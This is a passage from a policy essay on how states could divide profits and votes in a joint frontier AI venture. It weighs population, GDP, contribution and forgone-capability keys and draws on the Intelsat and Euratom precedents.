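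A population key divides shares by population, on the grounds that every person has an equal claim. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain argued in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991) that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, so each country's emission allowance should follow its population. Equal division is a natural starting point for the atmosphere because nobody made it. A trained AI model is different because the people who built it and the investors who paid for it can claim more than an equal part.

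But some of what goes into a model resembles a commons. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), which models when governments could tax the gains from automation to fund a basic income, points out that AI's value may depend on workers, users, writers, public research and natural resources in many countries. The country that hosts or taxes a leading AI firm therefore may not have the only legitimate claim to its profits. This supports giving population some weight, but the right amount is unclear because nobody has measured how much of a model's value comes from Nigerian text or Indian data workers.

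A population key would also pay governments, which need not pass anything on to their citizens. India's 36.3 per cent would satisfy the equal claims of Indians only if Indians themselves benefited from it. Every key has this problem, but it is most serious for a population key, because the claims of individuals are the whole justification for dividing shares by population.

MacAskill and Hadshar consider a project so successful that it becomes a de facto world government. They argue that after AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, either with digital citizens or with artificial wombs and robots that raise the children. If votes were allocated by population, the fastest-growing country could take control. They therefore prefer weighted votes that are fixed at the start, though they concede that fixed weights could become very disproportionate as populations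 change. Negotiators could reduce this problem by counting only biological citizens when they update the weights and capping how much a country's weight can rise at each revision, but someone would still have to decide who counts as a citizen.

### Ability to pay, and payment

The United Nations divides its regular budget among members by what it calls capacity to pay. It starts from national income, then gives discounts to countries with low income per head or heavy debts. No member pays more than 22 per cent or less than 0.001 per cent. This is a strong precedent for dividing costs by income but a poor one for dividing ownership that way, because a rich country's ability to pay more is no reason for it to receive more. The UN itself gives each member one vote in the General Assembly, however much it pays.

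A GDP key for ownership therefore needs a further argument. Governments could agree to contribute in proportion to GDP, in which case the GDP key and the contribution key give the same result. They might also use GDP as a rough measure of how much of the world economy AI will disrupt, or of which countries could build frontier AI. GDP is a bad measure of ability to build frontier AI, since the EU has 26.5 per cent of the members' GDP in the table but 5.6 per cent of their assumed computing power.

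The choice between market rates and PPP substantially changes large countries' shares. In the equal-weight blend, switching to PPP lowers the United States' share by 2.9 percentage points and raises India's by 1.7. Market rates suit a rule about contributions, because the venture has to buy chips at world prices, while PPP suits a rule about living standards. A government that argues for PPP when members divide profits and for market rates when they divide the bill is using each measure for its proper purpose, but it also benefits financially from the combination.

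Statisticians revise GDP figures, sometimes by a lot. When Nigeria's statisticians moved the base year to 2019 and began to count more of the digital and informal economy, they raised the country's 2019 GDP by 40.8 per cent, according to the IMF. If the same correction applies to 2025, Nigeria would hold 0.26 per cent of the six-member venture under the old method and 0.36 per cent under the new one. The IMF has no GDP figures for Cuba or North Korea, which are not IMF members, and publishes none for Syria after 2010. A treaty that divides shares by GDP needs a rule for revisions and another for missing data.

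The contribution key is an older idea. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that partners should divide common funds in the proportion in which they paid them in. Investors in a frontier AI venture could lose everything, and few would put money in without a return that covers this risk. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers a stricter version, in which people are entitled to whatever they acquire justly or receive through voluntary exchange, whatever pattern of ownership results. On this view, Nigeria has no complaint about its zero share, because it put in nothing and still has everything it had before.

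That last step fails if the project harms outsiders. A Nigerian bank that loses money to AI-enabled fraud is worse off, and Nigeria never consented to the venture. The contribution key also lets states turn existing wealth into future wealth. Nigeria's 2025 GDP was about $291 billion, so matching the American subscription in the example would take a sixth of a year's national output.

Contributions are hard to value. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an American-led partnership of allies and companies, lists chips, talent, data and energy as the resources for frontier training. It suggests that Britain and Canada could bring AI talent and their trusted intelligence relationship with the United States. Chips and electricity have market prices, but researchers' salaries may be far below their value to the project, and trust between intelligence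 services has no price. Members could pay market rates for everything they can buy and count only cash towards shares, but a state whose main offering is trust would then receive nothing for it. Intelsat instead based shares on each member's use of the satellites.

A dollar paid before anyone knows whether the venture will work carries more risk than a dollar paid after its first success. If both buy the same number of shares, states have a reason to wait. To offset this, the venture could raise the share price over time, as private companies usually do, or credit early payments at more than face value.

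### Compensation for a loss

The forgone-capability key treats a share as compensation for agreeing not to build frontier AI. A state that could have built it is left worse off by agreeing, while everyone else gains some safety. It seems unfair for that state to bear the whole loss. There is also a practical argument for compensation, because the states with the most to give up are the ones whose abstention most benefits the others.

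A close parallel in emissions policy is grandfathering, which bases a polluter's allowance on its past emissions. The EU gave away most permits on roughly this basis when it opened its carbon market in 2005. Supporters of grandfathering point to the investments that firms made in good faith under the old rules. Critics reply that it rewards whoever polluted most. This criticism also applies to AI if frontier development is dangerous, since compensation is normally due only to someone who had a right to continue. Few people would think a factory deserves payment for no longer poisoning a river, though the people downstream might sensibly pay it to stop if no court could make it. Similarly, compensating a state for stopping AI development could be prudent even if the state has no just claim to compensation.

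The United States gets 80 per cent in the table because the key is based on the computing power a country has, although it is supposed to compensate the country for what it gives up. If American companies do the venture's work in American data centres, the United States gives up very little. If it gave up nothing and only the other five received shares under this key, China's share would rise from 11.1 to 55.6 per cent, the EU's to 27.8, Japan's to 11.1 and India's to 5.6. Drafters should therefore count only the capability that a state closes down or hands over, after subtracting the work that the project sends back to its territory.

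Even with that correction, the key gives nothing to countries that never had a programme. Nigeria also gives up the option of starting one, though that option is distant. A state might fairly ask why its share should depend on how poor it used to be.

### Need and exposure to harm

None of the five keys measures how badly a country needs the money or how much AI may hurt it. Henry Shue's *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) argued that poor people's emissions for basic needs should have priority over the luxury emissions of the rich. An equivalent rule for AI would direct profits first to countries that cannot meet basic needs. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives similar priority to the worst-off members of society, permitting inequalities only where those members benefit. Charles Beitz applied this principle to the whole world, but Rawls, in *The Law of Peoples*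 (1999), accepted only a more limited duty to assist struggling societies.

One possible formula divides each member's population by its income per head and sets shares in proportion to the result. With PPP figures, India would receive 59 per cent of the six-member venture, China 23, Nigeria 12, the EU 3, the United States 2 and Japan 1. No government that is paying for the data centres would accept this for the whole venture. If the formula applied only to a reserved tenth of the profits, it would give Nigeria 1.2 per cent of all profits and cost the United States much less than the population-heavy blend does.

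Exposure to harm differs from need, because a rich country can be heavily exposed. A country that earns its foreign currency from call centres may lose more than a poorer country of farmers, and one with many old computer systems is an easier target for AI-enabled attacks. An ownership share could work as insurance, since it pays most when AI earns most, which is probably also when AI displaces the most workers. The insurance would fail if AI did much harm while the project earned little, for example because competition had driven prices down. A fund that pays for proven losses would match the harm more closely than equity, but it would need money before the project had made any.

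### Building up in order to be paid

If shares reward capability, states have a reason to acquire more of it before shares are calculated. In the six-member example, India has 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the members together have 90 per cent. If India doubles its capacity and the others add none, its share under the forgone-capability key rises from 1/90 to 2/91, or from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. If that key has a weight of 20 per cent, India's share of the venture rises by 0.22 percentage points.

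That becomes more tempting as the expected value of the venture rises. If the venture is worth $1 trillion, India gains $2.2 billion, a small fraction of the $38 billion that Epoch AI gives as the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. If governments come to believe it is worth $20 trillion, the same doubling brings $43 billion. The state also keeps its chips, which it can use, rent out or sell to the project, so the real cost of the build-up is well below the purchase price.

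The other members lose what India gains, and they can respond by building more computers too. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock analysed contests in which each competitor's chance of winning, or share of the prize, equals its share of the total spending. Suppose six equally placed states compete this way for $200 billion, a fifth of a $1 trillion venture, and the extra computers have no other use. In Tullock's model, each state spends about $28 billion, or $167 billion in total, and each gets the same sixth it would have had if nobody had spent anything. In reality the computers would have other uses, which reduces the waste but increases the danger, because the world would then have more computers suitable for frontier training.

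Something similar happened under the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that let companies in developing countries sell credits for cutting emissions. Some chemical plants earned credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that they produced as a by-product, and the credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas. The researcher Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that some plants had produced less HFC-23 while they could not claim credits for it and increased production once they could.

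A state could exploit the key without building anything, because a threat may be enough to win it a larger weight in the negotiations. Forethought describes how America's allies could press it to accept a joint project. They could start their own AI programme, threaten to race and cut corners on safety, or buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project. Forethought wants this pressure to produce cooperation, and thinks the threats might not need to be very credible if the demands are modest. If the treaty included a forgone-capability key, buying those chips would also increase the buyer's shareholding.

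The obvious remedy is to count computing power on a date that has already passed, so that nothing a state does now can raise its share. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 based most rich countries' emission targets on their 1990 emissions, so they could not get larger allowances by polluting more after the talks began. But the baseline soon stopped reflecting actual emissions. Industry collapsed in Russia and Ukraine, which left both countries with large surpluses of allowances that they had done nothing to earn.

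AI computing changes much faster than national emissions. Anthropic's spending on it has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a cut-off two years before signature would count only a sixteenth of the computing a developer had when its government signed. States that had built since then would give up the most and receive little in return, so they might refuse to join. The historical data are also incomplete, partly because companies keep their capacity secret. Governments would argue over the date, each favouring the year in which it looked strongest. An early date can also give states a reason to start building if they expect a second treaty with a later cut-off.

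Other remedies also have drawbacks. Averaging over several years reduces the gain from a last-minute build-up but still rewards a long one. Using the square root of computing power would limit the American share, which falls from 80 to 52 per cent in the example, but small states would gain more from cheating. If India doubled its capacity, its share under the key would rise by 2.3 points with the square root, instead of 1.1 without it. A record of trained models is harder to inflate quickly than a stock of chips, though a state could copy or lightly modify an existing model and present it as a programme.

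The most promising combination is probably a past cut-off date, a low weight for the key and a cap on what any state can gain from it. Chips bought after the date could still earn a share, but only as a contribution, once the state had handed them to the project. A state that bought chips to improve its position would then have to give them up to benefit, and the project could at least use them.

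### Bostrom's comparison of inequality

Most of these keys divide ownership among governments. Bostrom argues that letting people everywhere buy shares may spread ownership more widely than public ownership by one country. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person holds everything. He estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for open shareholding and about 0.96 for a project owned by the United States alone.

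If a fraction p of humanity holds everything in equal parts and everyone else holds nothing, the Gini is 1 − p. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's people, which gives the second figure, 0.958. Bostrom generously assumes that every American has an equal stake, so the true figure for a national project would be somewhat higher.

The first figure is less certain. Bostrom starts from a Gini of 0.89 for global wealth and raises it a little, because the richest 1 per cent of Americans own about 35 per cent of the country's wealth but 54 per cent of its publicly traded shares. This adjustment may be too small. The richest 1 per cent of people worldwide own almost half of all wealth, and if the gap between wealth and share ownership is as wide worldwide as in America, they own roughly two-thirds of the shares. If they own 65 per cent, the next 9 per cent of people own 30 per cent and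 the remaining 90 per cent own 5 per cent, the Gini would be 0.91 even if everyone within each group owned the same amount. Ownership within each group is certainly unequal, so the Gini under these assumptions would be higher.

The wealth data also cover only adults, while the 4.2 per cent includes children. About two-thirds of the world's people are adults. If children count as owning nothing, Bostrom's range for open shareholding rises to between 0.93 and 0.95.

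Open shareholding probably still comes out ahead, since 0.96 is close to the minimum for any project that benefits only Americans. Bostrom adds that governments in many countries would tax the dividends and spend some of the money on people who own no shares. But the margin is too small to support much of the argument. He also assumes that ownership of AGI Corp would be distributed like ownership of the rest of the stock market, and it would be more concentrated if the founders kept large stakes.

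If each government divides its stake equally among its citizens, as Bostrom assumes for the American case, a joint project can do much better than either. The nine founding members in Forethought's plan have about 9.5 per cent of the world's people. If the venture had only their shares, in the planned proportion of 52 to 15, the Gini would be 0.94. Adding the free 10 per cent, divided by population among the remaining countries, would lower it to 0.80. For the six-member venture, the Gini would be 0.74 with the equal-weight blend. With a pure population key it would still be 0.50, because half of humanity lives outside the venture. These figures understate inequality, since governments seldom divide anything equally, but they suggest that a modest free share for outsiders reduces inequality more than opening the stock to foreign buyers.

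### Separate keys for profits and votes

Bostrom applies the same coefficient to money and to influence, but even in an ordinary company, the people who receive the money may not be the ones who vote. He notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies that make up the S&P 500 index. The dividends on those shares go to the millions of savers whose money they manage.

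The reasons behind the allocation keys also apply differently to rights to income and rights to vote. Compensation for a loss and relief of need are reasons to give a state money, and extra votes would serve neither purpose very well. Exposure to danger is mainly a reason to give a state a say in decisions, because a dividend does little to make up for the harm done by a badly tested model. Contribution supports both rights, because investors want a return and enough votes to stop others from wasting their capital.

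MacAskill and Hadshar would separate votes from benefits by giving fixed votes to a coalition of democratic countries, and major benefits and credible guarantees of sovereignty to the countries outside it. Part of their case is a simple model of how a project might fall under authoritarian control. If each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian impulses, and four leaders would have to conspire, the chance that all four have such impulses is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. The model treats the leaders as independent, although political movements spread across borders. The result also depends on how many countries it takes to control the votes. If one member has 52 per cent of the votes and decisions need a simple majority, that member can control the project alone, and the risk remains 20 per cent however widely profits are shared.

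The six-member venture might divide profits 50 per cent by contribution, 30 per cent by population and 20 per cent by forgone capability. It might allocate half the votes by contribution and split the other half equally among the members.

| | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43.6% | 33.3% |
| China | 22.7% | 18.3% |
| European Union | 13.5% | 17.3% |
| India | 13.1% | 10.3% |
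| Japan | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Nigeria | 1.8% | 8.3% |

The United States receives the largest return but cannot pass anything alone. Japan paid in twice as much as India and has more votes, but India earns more than twice as much as Japan. Nigeria has paid nothing, but its 8.3 per cent of the votes lets it bargain over how the project uses its models.

When votes and profits are divided by separate keys, members with many votes but a small share of the profits may vote for cheap access to the models instead of dividends, as Norland and Estia could do at Varra's expense. Nigeria and Japan would bear little of the cost of such a vote, while India would bear a good deal. A venture with separate keys therefore needs a charter rule for when it must pay out profits, and changing that rule should require the consent of the members with the largest profit shares.

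## Intelsat: shares that followed use of the system

Intelsat, the consortium of states that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, divided its ownership by a sixth key, each member's use of the system. Under the rules in force from 1973, a member that accounted for 5 per cent of the members' satellite use owned 5 per cent of the organisation, supplied 5 per cent of its capital and received 5 per cent of the returns. For almost eight and a half years before that, an interim agreement had fixed the members' percentages in advance and given the United States a majority of the votes.

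### The interim agreement of 1964

In 1962 the US Congress authorised the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) as a private company that would represent the United States in the future system, according to COMSAT. Two years later the United States agreed terms with Canada, Australia, Japan and a group of European countries. COMSAT held the largest share and managed the system. The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists quotas for 19 founders. Each founder's quota determined how much it paid, how much it owned and how many votes it had.

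| | Quota in 1964 | Quota if newcomers took the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| 15 European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | none | 17.0 |

According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the quotas were based on estimates of telephone traffic. These included long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, which raised the American figure. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1 per cent and its guaranteed minimum as 50.5 per cent, but the annex lists the initial share as 61.0 per cent. Newcomers could together take at most 17 per cent, and every founder's quota shrank in proportion to make room. The American quota could therefore fall only to 50.6 per cent (83 per cent of 61.0), still a majority.

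The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the supporters' votes had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5 points. These included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, charges to users and COMSAT's fee as manager. Passing them therefore required both the United States and some of its allies.

This rule protects partners better than a fixed threshold does. In Forethought's plan for an AI project, the American share of the votes can rise above two-thirds when companies buy non-voting equity. Under the Intelsat rule, the United States would have needed 12.5 points from others however large its own share became.

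European countries voting together could at first block any of the fourteen kinds of decision, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 votes to add to the American ones. But the required margin dropped to 8.5 votes if the committee had not decided within 60 days on the choice of satellite for the first global network, or on budgets, contracts and launches in the early phases. The United States and those three countries could then outvote all of Europe. According to Forethought, the United States had insisted on including the three in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

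New members weakened the European position further. Once countries outside the European bloc had taken about 4.4 per cent of the shares, they and the three non-European founders could supply the full 12.5 points without European votes. In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, though members have less reason to force a vote when they know how it would go.

The founders estimated that the system would cost $200 million, and Britain's quota of 8.4 per cent came to $16.8 million. If the system cost more, a member could decline to pay extra. Other members could then pay its part, and the quotas would shift towards those who paid. A joint AI project with fast-growing costs could use the same rule to avoid forcing members out, but its poorer members would steadily lose votes.

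### Why the United States accepted a temporary majority

The United States did not need its partners' money. COMSAT's first public share sale raised $200 million, as much as the estimated cost of the whole system, and the company had ordered the first satellite before the partners signed. In Forethought's account, the American government wanted a quick success in the space race and a network that would spread its influence in developing countries. AT&T was planning its own system, which would mainly serve rich countries, and new Atlantic cables could take away traffic.

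The decisions that mattered most to the United States, above all the choice of satellite type, would therefore come early. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations. The American government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler stations, and it got them. Losing votes after that would matter much less to the United States.

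Both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms later. They accepted American control for an interim period in return for a commitment to negotiate a permanent agreement. The American negotiators expected to make this concession and tried to keep the interim period as long as possible.

The interim agreement set January 1970 as the target for the permanent arrangements, but it stayed in force until a successor replaced it. The successor needed approval from two-thirds of the member states, together holding two-thirds of the quotas, so it could not take effect without the United States. Talks began in February 1969, and the new agreements entered into force on 12 February 1973, three years late.

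The United States eventually gave up its majority, although it could have blocked the change. One likely reason is that a worldwide network needed ground stations in other countries, so American control of the satellites alone was of little use. But the leader of an AI project may depend less on its partners over time, especially if it already has the chips it needs. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would be less willing to make this kind of trade if it expected its dominance to grow. Partners in an AI project would be safer with a fixed date on which the leader's votes fall, whether or not talks succeed, than with a promise to negotiate.

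### One member's year under the permanent rules

The permanent rules measured use by what members paid. The operating agreement, in the copy published by the Government of Malta, reset the shares on 1 March each year. Each member's share was based on its proportion of all members' average daily charges for satellite use over the preceding six months.

Suppose a member enters the year with a 4 per cent share. Over the six months, its charges average $27,400 a day, and all members' charges together average $548,000 a day. Its new share is therefore 5 per cent, so it has to buy the extra percentage point from members whose shares have fallen.

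The price depends on Intelsat's valuation, which is the original cost of its assets minus depreciation and debts. If the assets cost $700 million, with $250 million in depreciation and $50 million in debts, the valuation is $400 million and one percentage point costs $4 million. The member also owes 5 per cent of any new capital the board calls for. If the board calls for $60 million for satellites, the member pays $3 million.

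At the same rate of use, the member pays $10 million in charges over the following year, out of $200 million from all the members. Intelsat first covers its running costs, which are $80 million in this example. It then repays $80 million of the members' capital, in line with depreciation, and distributes the remaining $40 million as compensation for the use of their capital. The member receives 5 per cent of each payment, which gives it $4 million in repaid capital and $2 million in compensation. The $2 million is a 10 per cent return on its $20 million stake.

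The 10 per cent is only an example, because the operating agreement set no figure. It required the board to set a rate as close as possible to the cost of money on world markets, while allowing for the risk of investing in Intelsat. Compensation came last in the order of payments, so in a bad year the members might receive less than the board's rate, or nothing.

The member pays $10 million in charges and gets $6 million back, so its net payment is $4 million, or 5 per cent of the running costs. If the board raised charges by a fifth and distributed the extra money, the member would pay $12 million and get $8 million back, leaving its net payment unchanged. When shares match use, members have little reason to quarrel about whether the venture should make profits or sell at cost.

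Tying shares to use removes the risk Varra faced in the four-state AI venture, that the other owners would choose cheap access over profits. But it protects only owners that use the system. A state that held a share as compensation and used the models very little would still lose whenever the board cut prices.

Even in Intelsat, shares did not match use exactly. Every member had to hold at least 0.05 per cent, even if it used nothing. A member whose traffic was growing could ask to keep its old share and avoid buying more, provided other members were willing to take the difference. In the example, a member that stayed at 4 per cent would get back $4.8 million of its $10 million in charges and so would pay the others for the capital they had supplied in its place.

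Resetting the shares annually also limited disruption. Frequent changes would have repeatedly altered who sat on the board, and the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) warned that this could make the board less effective.

### Votes and management from 1973

The permanent agreement separated votes from ownership in several ways. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) based a member's votes on the part of its share that came from international traffic and from domestic traffic across seas or exceptional natural barriers. If a fifth of the use behind a 5 per cent share was ordinary domestic traffic, the member could vote only 4 per cent. Ordinary domestic use therefore gave a country no extra control over the international service.

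No governor on the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Any excess went to the other governors in equal parts, which gave the smallest the largest proportional increase. If one governor was entitled to 52 per cent and there were 20 others, each of the others gained 0.6 percentage points. A governor with 1.5 per cent then had 2.1 per cent, while one with 10 per cent had 10.6 per cent.

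The board tried to decide unanimously. When it failed, an important decision needed the approval of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. Opponents therefore needed both more than a third of the votes and at least four governors to block a decision. The United States had enough votes on its own, but it needed three other governors to join it. In a parliamentary paper, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives counted the end of the American veto among the main gains of the new agreement.

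About 20 governors represented the largest investors or groups of investors. Up to five more could represent regional groups of at least five members, whatever their combined share. A small country could therefore be represented on the board even if it used the system little, though its group's votes still depended on how much the members used it.

Two larger bodies gave each member one vote and required a two-thirds majority on substantive matters. The Assembly of Parties, made up of governments, considered long-term policy and treaty amendments. The Meeting of Signatories, made up of the governments or telephone companies that had invested, set general rules for charges and approved large increases in the capital limit. The treaty gives each signatory one vote in this second body, although Forethought describes its votes as weighted. The board made the decisions on satellites, budgets and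 contracts, and the treaty barred the other bodies from interfering with the board's powers.

COMSAT's position changed more slowly. It continued to manage the satellites under a contract that ended in February 1979, six years after the agreement took effect. A director general answerable to the board then took over completely, while COMSAT remained the American investor. During the interim period, COMSAT had managed the project while holding most of the votes on the committee that supervised its work. An AI project run by a company from its largest member state would have the same conflict of interest, and a handover might be harder because the company's staff would know how to train the models.

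### Contracts and inventions

Members also hoped to gain work for their industries. The interim agreement required COMSAT and the committee to seek the best equipment at the best price. When bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, COMSAT and the committee were to spread contracts among the members roughly in proportion to quotas. Under the 1973 agreement, a member's share no longer helped its companies win contracts. Intelsat had to hold open international tenders, with some exceptions, and choose between equally good bids in a way that would encourage worldwide competition.

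Under either agreement, a member's access to inventions did not depend on the size of its share, so a country with 0.05 per cent had the same rights to use them as the United States. The interim terms normally let every member, and companies in its territory, use inventions from Intelsat contracts free of charge for Intelsat's satellites. From 1973, contractors generally kept ownership of their inventions, but members could use them free of charge for Intelsat satellites and the ground stations that worked with them. Members had to pay for other uses, on fair and reasonable terms.

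An AI project could copy the legal terms, but they would be much harder to enforce. Building a satellite for another purpose takes a factory and a launch, which a neighbouring country would probably notice, whereas a researcher who has learned a training method can use it for another purpose on an ordinary computing cluster. The interim agreement also excluded inventions connected with launchers, which could carry nuclear warheads as well as satellites. AI developers would have difficulty separating the dangerous part of their knowledge from the rest.

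### Competition and privatisation

Intelsat never required its members to stop building satellites. Under the 1973 agreement, a country that wanted a separate system for international public traffic had to consult the Assembly of Parties. The Assembly considered whether the system would do Intelsat significant economic harm, but it could only make recommendations. For domestic systems, members had to consult the board about technical compatibility. Systems built solely for national security were exempt from these rules. No country received a share as compensation for staying out of the industry, so Intelsat is not a precedent for such shares.

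Several groups of members later built regional systems, including Eutelsat and Arabsat, and in the 1990s fibre-optic cables took over Intelsat's direct telephone links. Competition forced Intelsat to lower its prices in rich countries. Because the treaty required the same price for the same type of use everywhere, Intelsat also had to lower its prices in poor countries, where it had few competitors and could have charged much more. This left it less able to pay for serving small users, whom the rule was meant to protect.

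Rich countries gradually lost interest in the arrangement, and the end of the Cold War removed much of its political value to the United States. The members agreed to turn Intelsat into a private company, and in 2001 their investment shares became ordinary company shares. Intelsat still had 27 governors shortly before the change, which SpaceNews reported was due on 18 July that year. A group of investment funds later agreed to buy the company at $18.75 a share. Converge Digest valued the deal at about $5 billion, including some $2 billion of debt.

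The states kept a small intergovernmental body, ITSO, to make sure the private company continued to provide a public service, but they left its funding open to negotiation. ITSO complains in its *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) that Intelsat set an arbitrary amount far below what the agreement entitled ITSO to. ITSO (2026) also reports that the states have lost several orbital positions they held in common, one of them through a request filed four days before a new protection took effect. This is ITSO's side of the dispute, but it suggests that states selling a joint AI company should secure their remaining rights, and the money to enforce them, before the sale.

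### A use key for AI

Satellite use was a good basis for dividing shares because it was easy to measure and because capacity taken by one user was unavailable to others. A circuit carrying a call between Paris and New York could not carry another call at the same time. The chips that run an AI model are limited in the same way, though the finished model is not. An AI venture could therefore measure each member's use in chip-hours, or in payments for them, and divide ownership of its data centres accordingly. It could not measure use this way for members that received the model's weights and ran them on their own machines.

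Training costs are harder to divide by use, because members have to pay them before there is anything to use. Intelsat's founders could estimate demand from existing telephone traffic. An AI project could similarly start from members' spending on today's models, but that may be a poor guide to their use of a much more capable one.

It would also be hard to decide which country's use counts. If an American company sells a Nigerian bank a service that runs on the venture's model, the use could be credited to either country. Crediting the country of the company that pays the venture would favour states with large software industries. Crediting the final customer's country would be fairer to Nigeria, but the venture would need commercial data that companies may not want to share.

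However the venture measures use, rich countries will probably use more AI than poor ones. If use followed GDP, Nigeria would hold almost no share of the six-member venture. Intelsat's regional board seats and the bodies where each member had one vote gave small users a little more say, but no larger part of the returns. Basing shares on use is a sensible way to divide the costs of a service, but it does not help people who lose their jobs to AI and cannot afford to use it.

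The price of new shares would cause another problem. Intelsat could let growing users buy in at cost because it kept returns near the cost of capital, so its shares were worth roughly what members had put in. If an AI venture's assets were valued at $100 billion by the same method but the venture could be sold for $1 trillion, a member whose share of use rose by one percentage point would pay $1 billion for a stake worth $10 billion. Members would have a strong reason to run pointless queries before each reset, and as owners they would recover part of what they paid for those queries. To prevent this, the venture could charge the market price for new shares, or it could hold returns down as Intelsat did and pass the gains to users.

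Forethought regards Intelsat as evidence that states can quickly build a commercially and strategically important technology together. The United States had invited no partners before August 1962, but it had an agreement two years later and global coverage by 1969. That reading is fair for the civilian system, but Intelsat moved quickly partly because the Europeans had little bargaining power. They considered threatening to build a rival system and concluded that they lacked the technology. In AI, the United States depends on foreign chip suppliers, which gives its partners more bargaining power, and they may hold out for better terms.

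The military stakes are higher too. Armed forces could build their own satellites and leave civilian traffic to Intelsat, but a general-purpose AI model that helps engineers find flaws in software can also help an army exploit them. Forethought suggests confining full access to the technology to a few close allies, or using AI to check that nobody uses the models for military purposes. Confining access would leave most states as customers. Checking for military use depends on monitoring that does not yet exist, and the member hosting the data centres would be in the best position to evade it.

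## Euratom: shares and votes fixed by treaty

The founders of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) wrote fixed numbers for shares and votes into their treaty, whereas Intelsat recalculated its members' shares every year. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the treaty on 25 March 1957, less than two years after agreeing to explore the idea. The English text published by CVCE (1997), a research centre in Luxembourg, contains two scales of payment and two sets of weighted votes, and gives no formula for any of them.

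| | Operating budget (%) | Research budget (%) | Votes on the research budget | Votes on other weighted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 28 | 30 | 30 | 4 |
| West Germany | 28 | 30 | 30 | 4 |
| Italy | 28 | 23 | 23 | 4 |
| Belgium | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 7.9 | 6.9 | 7 | 2 |
| Luxembourg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Needed to pass | | | 67 of 100 | 12 of 17 |

Governments can settle numbers like these quickly, because they need no statistics and can stop negotiating once everyone accepts the result. Changing Euratom's numbers was much harder. A new scale of payments needed a unanimous vote of the Council, where each government had one representative, and new voting weights needed a treaty amendment ratified by every member.

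### Votes on the research budget

Each member's votes on the research budget closely matched its payments, but its influence did not. France and Germany had 60 votes together and needed only one of Italy, Belgium or the Netherlands to pass a budget. If either France or Germany opposed it, the other needed all three. Italy's 23 votes therefore gave it the same influence as the Netherlands' 7, although Italy paid more than three times as much. Luxembourg's one vote could never change the result.

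These votes also covered only yearly spending within a longer research programme. The Council had to adopt each programme unanimously, according to CORDIS's *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*. Luxembourg therefore had no influence over the annual budget but could veto the programme behind it.

The founders avoided that veto for the first programme by writing it into the treaty. The treaty allowed spending of up to 215 million units of account over five years, with each unit worth one US dollar. Under the research scale, France and Germany would each pay up to 64.5 million, Italy 49.5 million, Belgium 21.3 million, the Netherlands 14.8 million and Luxembourg 0.4 million. The Council could rearrange the programme by qualified majority but had to be unanimous to raise the ceiling.

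A fixed ceiling like this would work badly for an AI project. If the project's costs grew as fast as Anthropic's spending on computing, the members would have to reopen the agreement almost at once, and any member could demand something in return for its consent.

### What members paid and what came back

The second programme, for 1963 to 1967, provided 425 million units, nearly twice as much as the first. By then the members wanted different kinds of reactor. France was building reactors of its own design that ran on natural uranium, while German industry was turning to American designs that needed enriched uranium. Euratom put much of its own effort into ORGEL, a heavy-water design it developed at its research centre in Ispra, Italy, but no large member adopted it. Cheap oil had also made nuclear power less urgent.

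Governments began to compare what they paid with the contracts that their laboratories and companies received. The demand that the two should match became known as *juste retour*, or fair return. France had a particular reason to make this demand, since none of Euratom's four research centres was in France.

When the second programme ended, the members could not agree on a third. From 1968 Euratom ran on one-year programmes, and the members divided its research into a common part, which all six funded, and complementary parts, which only the interested members funded. They adopted their next multi-year programme in 1973.

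Contracts mattered so much partly because members shared the other main benefit, knowledge, equally. Any member could obtain a licence to use Euratom's discoveries, whatever it had paid. A country that paid 30 per cent of the first programme's 215 million units and received 25 per cent of the contracts would pay 64.5 million and get back 53.8 million. Its finance minister could point to a loss of 10.8 million, while the value of the knowledge would not appear in any accounts.

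A guaranteed return would have removed the complaint, but the managers would have had to choose some suppliers by nationality, and members would have gained less from pooling their money. The European Space Agency accepts these drawbacks. It compares each member's share of contracts with its share of payments and tries to keep the two close, which gives governments a reason to keep paying.

This rule would be harder to follow in an AI project, because so much of the money would go to a few chip companies. In the six-member venture described earlier, the five members other than the United States pay $50 billion of the first $100 billion. If the venture spent $60 billion of the $100 billion on American chips, the five could win at most $40 billion in contracts. They would have to take some of their return in another form, such as computing time or data centres on their territory. Alternatively,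 members could pay only for the parts they wanted, as Euratom's members eventually did, but the largest training runs need money from every member at once.

### Joint undertakings

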